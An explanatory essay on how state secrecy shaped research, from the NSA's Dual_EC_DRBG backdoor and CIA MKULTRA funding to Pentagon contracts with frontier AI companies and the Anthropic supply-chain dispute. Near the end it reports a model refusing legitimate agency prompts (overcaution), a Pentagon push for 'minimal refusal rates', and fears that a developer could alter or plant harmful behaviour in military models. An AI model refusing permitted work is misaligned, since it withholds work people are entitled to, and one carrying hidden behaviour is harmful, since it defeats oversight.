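President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, issued in September 1985, did not include a grey area between open and classified research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. If the federal government funds such research at a university or laboratory and wants to control the results for national security, it must classify them. Before awarding a grant, agencies are supposed to decide whether classification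 is necessary.

The directive has several gaps. It exempts restrictions required by statute, so export controls and patent secrecy orders can still apply. Officials can also classify work after it has begun. The definition depends on whether researchers would ordinarily publish the results, so a university that signs a contract restricting publication may put its project outside the policy. A president can also withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

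### A random-number generator and lost trust

After its disputes with the academics, the NSA turned to research funding and technical standards, which it could influence without stopping anyone from publishing. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that Inman obtained a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The agency had already influenced the Data Encryption Standard of 1977. It wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. The agency also seems to have suggested changes that strengthened the standard against a form of attack few outsiders then knew about. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had weakened the standard.

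A later standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, did more damage to trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets such standards, approved it in 2006 for generating random numbers. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to read the messages.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, but if the number is large, working backwards to find that number is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies P by *s* and uses the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

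Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. They see one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, which gives them the point *s* × Q. They multiply it by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

This point contains the next secret number, so they can predict all of the generator's later output, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know *d*.

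Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007, without accusing anyone of exploiting it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had written the standard and put a weakness in it. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year. Nobody has published *d*, so outsiders cannot prove that the NSA had it. But in 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable".

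The NSA's advice had been valuable because the agency knew things about codes that outsiders did not. After 2013, cryptographers had to consider that the agency might use this knowledge against them, and they had no reliable way to tell useful advice from sabotage. Secrecy caused this problem, since a back door that the NSA had announced would not have deceived anyone.

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) that his colleagues had become absorbed in elegant theoretical problems and neglected to protect ordinary people from mass surveillance. He partly blamed military funding. He found that, among papers from a leading conference that acknowledged American grants, the share naming the Defense Department rose from less than 15% in 2000–2010 to 65% in 2012–2015. He thought the money affected which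 problems cryptographers chose and made them less willing to criticise the government.

Rogaway's count is good evidence of who was paying, but it does not show what the same people would have studied with civilian money. He also blamed the field's academic culture, which rewarded theory for its own sake. The grants he counted were public, and the secrecy was in the standard, so his argument is a version of Forman's complaint about military money in physics.

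### DARPA's figures

By 2005 many computer scientists believed that DARPA was abandoning long-term university research, but they had little evidence beyond anecdotes. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) recounts that the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the agency for figures at the scientists' request. DARPA's total spending on computer science had risen from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount going to universities had fallen from $214 million (39%) to $123 million (21%).

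Other published figures look inconsistent with these, mainly because they count different things:

| What the figures cover | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computer science | $546 million (2001) | $583 million (2004) | +7% |
| Computer science contracts led by universities | $214 million (2001) | $123 million (2004) | −43% |
| University-led contracts, counted from 2002 | $207 million (2002) | $123 million (2004) | −41% |
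| University computer science, including subcontracts and classified work | $215 million (2002) | $161 million (2004) | −25% |
| DARPA's part of a federal programme for long-term computing research | $263 million (2002) | $176 million (2006) | −33% |

The figures that start in 2002 come from IEEE Spectrum, except for those on the federal programme, which John Marburger, the president's science adviser, gave to Congress. The federal programme covers companies as well as universities and runs two years later, so its figures can't be added to the others. Together, the figures suggest that universities lost less work than the headline numbers imply, because some became subcontractors to companies, though this was still a loss of control. Steve Keckler, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, said universities working as subcontractors did "more confined and less creative" research.

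It is unclear whether the $546 million budget was for 1995, as DARPA's written explanation states, or for 2001, as congressional staff stated. Other numbers in DARPA's explanation imply budgets of about $525 million in 2000 and $613 million in 2003, so 2001 is also plausible.

DARPA gave five reasons for the decline, and its own figures show how much each mattered. They appear in the record of the hearing published as the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (2005):

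- Universities' money for high-performance computing fell from $67 million to $14 million as DARPA moved from research to building supercomputers.
- Their money for research on intelligent software fell from about $28 million to $8 million as DARPA put the results into military applications.
- Their money for information security fell from $20 million to $4 million as DARPA classified more of this work.
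- They lost $11 million to $12 million a year when Congress cancelled DARPA's research on terrorist threats over privacy concerns.
- Classified spending on computer science grew markedly, and universities received none of the increase.

The first four reductions come to about $100 million, slightly more than the net loss of $91 million, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere. Greater classification of information security directly accounts for $16 million, about a sixth of the net loss, and the supercomputers account for more than half. Secrecy therefore explains a small part of the decline, and more of why universities did not share in DARPA's new spending.

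### Researchers' complaints and Tether's defence

The researchers complained about limits on openness as well as about the budget. John Markoff described several of these complaints in an April 2005 New York Times article, which the House committee reprinted. DARPA officials had told some scientists to remove already published results from their websites. DARPA asked Deborah Estrin's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, to remove public links to software for networks of small sensors. Edward Lee at Berkeley agreed not to publish a final report, although he had told officials that the data were already widely available.

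Many grants also required graduate students to be American citizens, though many students in the field were foreign. Leonard Kleinrock, who had helped create the forerunner of the internet with DARPA's money in the 1960s, turned down new funding because of this rule.

Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, told the House committee on 12 May 2005 that the agency had not decided to move away from universities or long-range research. DARPA was giving universities about $450 million a year across all fields, and its budget for basic research had roughly tripled since 1999. The agency funded solutions to military problems rather than academic disciplines, so computer scientists now had to share its money with biologists and materials scientists. He said his critics never identified the research that wasn't being done. In his view, they thought computer science was "entitled to be funded at the levels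 to which it has become accustomed".

Tether was right that DARPA's overall support for universities was strong, but this did not answer the complaint about computer science. Harsha notes that Tether's explanation also differed from the one DARPA had given the Senate two months earlier. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, asked two witnesses to send Tether a list of neglected research. Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office in the 1980s, sided with Tether and said times had changed.

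DARPA said that the universities' work on sensor networks was unclassified and that researchers could publish their ideas and algorithms, but it planned to protect the source code and the military applications. That plan is hard to reconcile with the spirit of NSDD-189. DARPA could answer that the project was applied research meant to lead to a military product, and that such work often falls under export controls. Universities were especially vulnerable to this argument because they received nearly four times as much from DARPA's budgets for applied research and technology development as from its budget for basic research.

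### Who could refuse, and at what cost?

| Control | Who could refuse? | What did refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Nobody outside the defence agency that requested it | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Threat of prosecution under export law | The author | Legal fees and the risk of an unpredictable trial |
| Condition on a grant or contract | The researcher or university | The money, and perhaps the students and equipment it paid for |
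| Voluntary review | The author or journal | No formal penalty |

A secrecy order was the most severe of these controls but also the easiest to fight in public. Davida could show reporters an order he could be imprisoned for violating, and the government backed down within two months. Voluntary review attracted less opposition because people who disliked it could decline to take part.

Grant conditions were milder than secrecy orders but probably affected more research. A scientist who refused them lost the money, and the refusal seldom made the news. How much this mattered depended on whether someone else would fund the work. Adleman could reject the NSA's offer because the National Science Foundation eventually funded him. By 2004 the foundation's computing directorate was accepting only 16% of proposals, about half its earlier rate. Few junior researchers could have turned DARPA down,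 as Kleinrock was famous enough to do, or raised $1.5 million a year from Google, Microsoft and Sun, as David Patterson at Berkeley did after DARPA rejected his proposal.

Later officials strengthened the protection for open research. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed that NSDD-189 remained in force. In 2010 Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the department's agencies to treat basic research, and applied research done on university campuses, as fundamental except in rare cases. He also told them not to require prepublication review of such work. Carter's rule would have made it harder for DARPA to ask Lee to withhold his report.

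No president is known to have withdrawn NSDD-189, so in 2026 it is still the default rule for federally funded fundamental research. Export regulations contain a similar exemption for research that researchers are free to publish. A university can lose that exemption if it accepts a sponsor's veto over publication or some restrictions on foreign participants. Since a presidential memorandum of January 2021, agencies have also relied more on rules that require researchers to disclose foreign jobs and funding when they apply for grants. These rules don't restrict what researchers publish, but they can affect who gets funded.

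## Did secrecy widen what researchers allowed themselves?

Leonard Kleinrock could turn down DARPA's money because he knew who was offering it and on what terms. Researchers who don't know their real sponsor can't make that choice. Secrecy can also loosen ethical limits by hiding a project from people who would object to it, and by letting officials classify facts that might embarrass them. In the documented cases, hiding the sponsor changed what the sponsor could get from researchers but seems to have had little effect on how they behaved, while keeping objectors away had a larger effect.

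### The Human Ecology Fund

Between 1953 and 1963 the CIA put about $25 million into MKULTRA, its research on controlling human behaviour. Some of its grants went through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a front organisation that became the Human Ecology Fund in 1961. The neurologist Harold Wolff had founded it in New York in 1954, and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, personally recruited him to run its secretly funded research. Price (2007), an anthropologist, lists more than 50 of the fund's grants from the early 1960s in *Buying a Piece of Anthropology*. They include:

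| Researcher | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Anne Warbasse | Self-image and reactions to isolation | $1,058 |
| Raymond Prince | How Yoruba healers treated mental illness | $4,060 |
| Robert Scott and Alan Howard | Behaviour in its social and cultural setting | $5,000 |
| Bernard Aaronson | Effects of personality on reactions to drugs | $12,900 |
| Iben Browning | Artificial intelligence | $40,000 |
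| Woody Bledsoe | Pattern recognition | $45,000 |
| William Carr | What determines Chinese behaviour | $48,480 |
| Charles Osgood | How systems of meaning compare across cultures | $83,406 |

MKULTRA's front also paid for AI research. Bledsoe, whose face recognition work was funded through a different CIA front, received another $35,000 to study the genetic code, and Browning received $7,500 to simulate a simple society on a computer. The list also shows $80,000 for Bledsoe's company, Panoramic Research, but this equals the sum of his two grants, so it may be the same money counted twice.

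CIA inspectors wrote in 1963 that once "key individuals" had qualified for a Top Secret clearance, the agency told them who was paying. Price thinks most researchers had no idea. He found no evidence that anyone on the list knew, and assumes nobody did. That assumption is probably too confident, since the CIA destroyed MKULTRA files and Bledsoe seems to have known that an intelligence agency was behind his work on faces. ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on Price's later book in which one contributor accepts that some anthropologists may have been partly aware of where their money came from.

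Wolff lied about the source of the money to at least one researcher, an anthropologist whom Cornell University had hired before learning that the CIA's security office would not clear her. Prince, a psychiatrist, did not know that the CIA was funding his research in Nigeria. The agency hoped he would learn about unfamiliar drugs and help it identify promising young people who might be useful to it. Howard and Scott studied how people in different cultures experienced bereavement and stress. LSE (2016), in a review of Price's later book, treats the use of their work for MKULTRA as a particularly distressing case.

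Nothing in these accounts suggests that Prince, Howard or Scott treated anyone worse because they did not know their sponsor. They did fairly ordinary research, but lost the chance to refuse the sponsor. Price argues that CIA staff then used findings on isolation, sleep loss and stress in the agency's 1963 interrogation manual, Kubark, which covers coercive methods. The manual has few citations, so it is hard to say how much any particular grant contributed to it. But the CIA did need the concealment. According to Price, academics were described in an internal summary of MKULTRA as unwilling to have their names associated with it.

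The people who most clearly broke ethical limits knew they were working for the CIA. In operations called Bluebird and Artichoke, the agency gave LSD and other powerful drugs to government employees and members of the public without telling them. David Rhodes, a psychologist who became the Human Ecology Fund's executive director in 1964, took part in attempts to dose unsuspecting people with an LSD spray. Secrecy probably helped cause this conduct as well as hide it, because the tests required subjects who did not know about them, and the CIA could hardly have defended that in public.

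### The inquiries of 1967 and the 1970s

In February 1967, after the press reported that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, President Johnson appointed a committee to review such arrangements. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, chaired it. One of the other two members was Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, who had earlier provided the money for MKULTRA.

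Their report, attached to *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*, recommended that no federal agency give covert financial support to the country's educational or private voluntary organisations. Johnson accepted this on 29 March and, as the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities later recorded, ordered existing support to end by 31 December. A footnote allowed exceptions for overriding reasons of national security, but never for educational, philanthropic or cultural organisations. Helms agreed that most of the support should stop, but he was deeply concerned about announcing a categorical ban, according to an editor's note to *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson*.

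The policy covered organisations. It did not mention companies such as Panoramic Research, or individual professors whom the CIA might approach directly.

In 1976 the Senate's Church Committee reported on 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations, not including Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, had made between 1963 and 1966. At least 108 of the grants involved covert CIA money, including more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences. The CIA considered genuine foundations a better cover than ones it controlled, so a researcher who checked a foundation's reputation could still have been deceived.

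The senators were also disturbed that the CIA was still using academics in its operations, and that it was restrained mainly by fear of exposure. But they left universities to set ethical standards, according to a passage reprinted in *American academic community and CIA*. At the agencies' request, they removed three chapters from their public report, including one called "Cover". A 1976 executive order protected research subjects more directly by requiring the CIA to follow the health department's rules on obtaining their consent. The CIA had not formally adopted any such rules before.

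### The 1947 memo

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the Oak Ridge, Tennessee, office of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the wartime atomic bomb project that January. He wanted any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" to be withheld and classified as Secret. When the memo became public in 1994, Deseret News (1994) pointed out that officials had claimed for decades that this kind of secrecy served only to protect national security.

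The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential committee, found the memo during its investigation. It reported in 1995 that the commission had kept experiments secret to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, even where nobody had expressly mentioned national security.

The most sensitive papers described how doctors working for the bomb project had injected patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributed and excreted it. The doctors did not expect the patients to benefit. In February 1947 a declassification officer who feared "a devastating lawsuit" called one of these papers "the most dangerous" because it gave locations and autopsy findings but did not mention consent.

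The commission was also writing rules to protect patients. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that an experiment have a chance of helping the patient and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. In November he asked for the patient's own written consent. According to ACHRE, officials would declassify papers only on experiments that met these conditions. The 17 plutonium injections that doctors had given before Wilson's letters met none of them, so officials kept those papers secret.

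At first, officials interpreted "human experiments" broadly enough to include routine checks on factory workers who might have been exposed to radiation. Until at least April 1949, according to ACHRE's notes, public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release. One medical adviser proposed that papers on some subjects be unclassified only if they would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the commission. A fuller report on the plutonium injections, written in 1950, became the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

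The injections came before Haywood's memo, so the memo cannot have caused them and only delayed their discovery. Doctors gave the injections inside a secret wartime project, and that secrecy may have made them easier to carry out. The commission's secrecy may have done more harm to later patients, because the commission barely circulated Wilson's letters. ACHRE found no evidence that Wilson's requirements appeared in research contracts or routinely reached the scientists they applied to.

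In February 1953, the Defense Department adopted the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, in a Top Secret memorandum. Researchers without the right clearance could not read it, though the Army issued an unclassified version that June.

### Total Information Awareness

DARPA began its Total Information Awareness programme in 2002, in response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The programme's director, the retired admiral John Poindexter, wanted software that could search huge numbers of private and government records for patterns that terrorists might leave, such as combinations of visa applications, vehicle rentals and chemical purchases. Investigators would then look into the people behind a suspicious pattern. DARPA described the programme openly, and it soon caused an uproar over privacy.

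Partly to appease the critics, Poindexter funded research on protecting privacy. CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004) describes two projects. Teresa Lunt, at the Palo Alto Research Center, was developing software to hide people's identities in the records, limit each analyst to the data they were authorised to see, and keep a permanent log to catch misuse. Latanya Sweeney, at Carnegie Mellon, developed a similar system for health records, which the government wanted to search for signs of a biological attack.

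In September 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its leading opponents, told Government Executive, "The lights are out" (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). But the same law let intelligence agencies continue work on counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The agencies could use these tools only for certain operations abroad or against people who were not US citizens.

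National Journal (2006) found from documents and intelligence sources that two of the most important parts of Total Information Awareness had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, an office at NSA headquarters. The system that tied the programme's tools together, which had a $19 million contract, was renamed "Basketball". Genoa II, which was meant to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". An employee of the main contractor reminded colleagues by email that Total Information Awareness "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

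The privacy research fared worse. Lunt offered to adapt her software for the NSA office, but its staff told her they did not want to work on anything Congress had declined to fund. Sweeney's software was finished but unused. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that Congress had driven the data mining out of public view while cutting off money for protecting privacy.

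The episode is fairly good evidence that outside critics restrain researchers. Their objections helped create the privacy projects, and the data mining continued after those projects ended, when the critics could no longer see it. But Lunt's account suggests that the congressional ban, rather than the secrecy of the successor programmes, ended her project. Nobody knows how well the safeguards would have worked. The council noted that protecting separate databases does not guarantee privacy once someone combines them.

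Congress had written the exception itself, so the intelligence agencies were not simply defying it. But Wyden still had to ask at a Senate hearing in February 2006 whether Poindexter's projects had moved elsewhere. The director of national intelligence said he did not know, and his deputy, a former NSA director, would answer only in closed session. National Journal found no documents showing that the NSA had used the tools in its domestic eavesdropping.

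### Project Maven and the Janus records

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. The company did not publicise the contract. In an email quoted by Business Insider, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, advised a colleague to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Most of the staff had no chance to object until March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role.

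Several thousand employees then signed a petition against the contract, and nearly a dozen resigned. Google told its staff that the project was worth "only" $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). On 1 June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

Maven is unusually good evidence of what happens when potential objectors don't know about a project, because the work stayed the same and only the staff's knowledge of it changed. The project met no widespread protest during six months of quiet work, but once it became public, the backlash ended any prospect of renewal in less than three months. The case differs from a state concealing a crime, because Google was a company keeping a contract quiet, partly to protect its reputation. Its employees and managers also disagreed about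 whether the work was wrong. Google finished the contract and, as The Intercept (2018) reported, did not promise to refuse other military work on AI. It has since agreed to let the armed forces use its models in classified systems, according to Fortune (2026).

Researchers on the Janus programme knew who their sponsor was. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, paid academics to improve face recognition and did not hide the programme's existence. The American Civil Liberties Union later sued the FBI under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained thousands of pages of records. According to a Washington Post story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the records showed that FBI and Defense Department officials worked closely with leading academics on software that the officials hoped could identify people from street cameras and drones.

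According to Biometric Update's *US allegedly developing domestic biometric surveillance; opposition mounts*, the resulting system became part of an FBI search tool called Horus. In response to the records, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to suspend federal use of face recognition. The academics could have declined IARPA's money, as Bledsoe could have declined King-Hurley's if he knew what King-Hurley was. The people the software might identify had no say and learned the details only because of a lawsuit. Janus therefore weakens the claim that researchers take part in surveillance research only when deceived.

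### Would it have happened in the open?

The radiation experiments allow a rough comparison between secret and open research. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) collected records of about 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. ACHRE found that agencies seldom classified research on human subjects after about 1950. By 1955, less than 5% of the Atomic Energy Commission's medical programme was classified. Some of the experiments that shocked Americans in 1993 had been published decades earlier in medical journals, and even in popular magazines and newspapers.

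Most of the 4,000 experiments used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body, and probably harmed nobody. But some would be unacceptable today, such as those that gave radioactive iodine to children who could not benefit from it. About 500 people in such studies faced more than a minimal risk of thyroid cancer, and ACHRE estimated one or two extra cases among them. The government had no comprehensive policy on consent until 1974, and agencies generally did little to enforce the requirements they had. Doctors' ordinary habits therefore explain a good deal of the misconduct, even without secrecy.

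People inside secret programmes also objected. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a former deputy medical director of the bomb project, recommended releasing one of the plutonium papers. In July 1947 the heads of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing it would not harm the national interest. They objected to the secrecy, not to the injections, and the commission overruled them. But the commission's leaders were disturbed by the injections too. *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012) transcribes Haywood's memo in full. In it, Haywood mentions that the general manager had already prohibited further work of this kind.

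Secret programmes can also have reviewers. From 1946 the bomb project required some researchers to submit their plans to a local committee before giving people radioactive materials, and the Atomic Energy Commission extended the system. Each committee had to include at least three physicians or researchers with relevant expertise. The committees checked the physical risks but did not enforce consent.

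ACHRE wanted stronger review for any future classified research on people, by an independent panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances. President Clinton adopted a weaker version in the White House's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He told agencies to write rules under which:

- researchers could never waive consent, and would have to tell subjects that the work was classified;
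- subjects would learn which agency was paying, with an exception only for studies of minimal risk;
- each review board would include a cleared member from outside the government;
- any board member could appeal against a decision to approve a project, first to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office.

The memorandum also called for a yearly public count of classified projects and their subjects. A single outsider can be outvoted but can also appeal, which gives that person more power than a vote alone would. But the rules work only if officials remember them. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the Energy Department's lawyers determined in 2015 that Clinton's policy still applied to the department, which then issued new guidance.

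Without secrecy, the CIA probably would not have run some of its drug tests. Secrecy mattered less in the radiation experiments. Doctors took similar liberties in unclassified research, and classification mostly delayed the discovery of the classified experiments. But delay could also allow more misconduct by postponing reform. Press reports led to the Katzenbach committee, and news stories about the radiation experiments led to ACHRE and then to Clinton's rules. If the CIA's drug tests had become public in 1955, Congress might have demanded consent rules while the tests were still under way.

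## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI companies?

Google's contract for Project Maven covered one task. In 2025 the Pentagon signed much broader agreements with companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support. The public therefore knew the funder and the maximum payment, but very little about what the companies had promised to do.

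### What the companies agreed to build

The fullest account is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

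The companies and the Pentagon also agreed to exchange information. The companies would provide their best language models, forecast the capabilities and risks of future models, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on missions and threats, share its plans for adopting AI, and provide datasets for testing models on military tasks.

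Those datasets could affect research more than the briefings. A company with a test based on a military task can adjust its next model until the model does well, without anyone ordering the company to change direction. The contracts refer to something similar, "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Gururaja's earlier study found that tests of this kind changed research on human language. Nothing released so far shows whether a company has changed its general models for the Pentagon, or only the versions it makes for government.

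Much of the rest is still secret. The Pentagon later added items to the list of what it was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amended OpenAI contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at its combatant commands. The government completely redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, which might include one.

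Members of Congress have also complained that they are not being informed. Senator Warren wrote in July, in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails against misuse.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime, but models also refuse things they should not. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military customer could therefore want fewer refusals for innocent reasons, but it could also want a model that helps with things the developer thinks no model should do.

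*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released contract that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The heavily redacted contract, labelled "P00003", expanded the 2025 agreement. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, shows that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the agreement with the same label.

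OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon and that the final contract did not include the phrase. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the contract was the final version, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Pentagon has since said, as OpenAI has, that the document was a draft released by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause.

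OpenAI's explanation and the lawyer's first answer are both plausible. The paper signed on 6 February does not settle the question, because a draft and a final contract could have the same label. Publishing the final text would show which account is right.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon proposed the wording. A state customer therefore tried to change how a model behaves, in a document the public learned about only through a lawsuit. If OpenAI had agreed, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing, because only people with access can test a model on a classified network, while anyone can test what the public version of ChatGPT refuses. Even the NSA's suspect random-number generator was a published standard that outsiders could examine.

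### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to work on Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic relaxed its rules for military customers, letting them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

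These prohibitions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for the prompts it received, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

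Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* (2026), one loophole that worried him was mass surveillance using data that companies sell. Anthropic could therefore oppose a use of Claude even if it was lawful.

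The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

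A commander has reason to worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier causes this uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. But this uncertainty is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

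### The government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

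Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and some others had up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two different laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." But the talks failed, and on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

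The early decisions were split. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures before her while the case continued (her reasons are in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war.

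### Two laws, two rulings

The final rulings also conflicted, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or other subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" that could deny a product's function |
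| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

Lin found little evidence that anyone feared sabotage. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the model does not change by itself. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque, but said it no longer trusted the company. Lin also cited Michael's email and the government's continued interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic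 model. News reports in April said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

The D.C. Circuit's majority took the risk from later versions of Claude more seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

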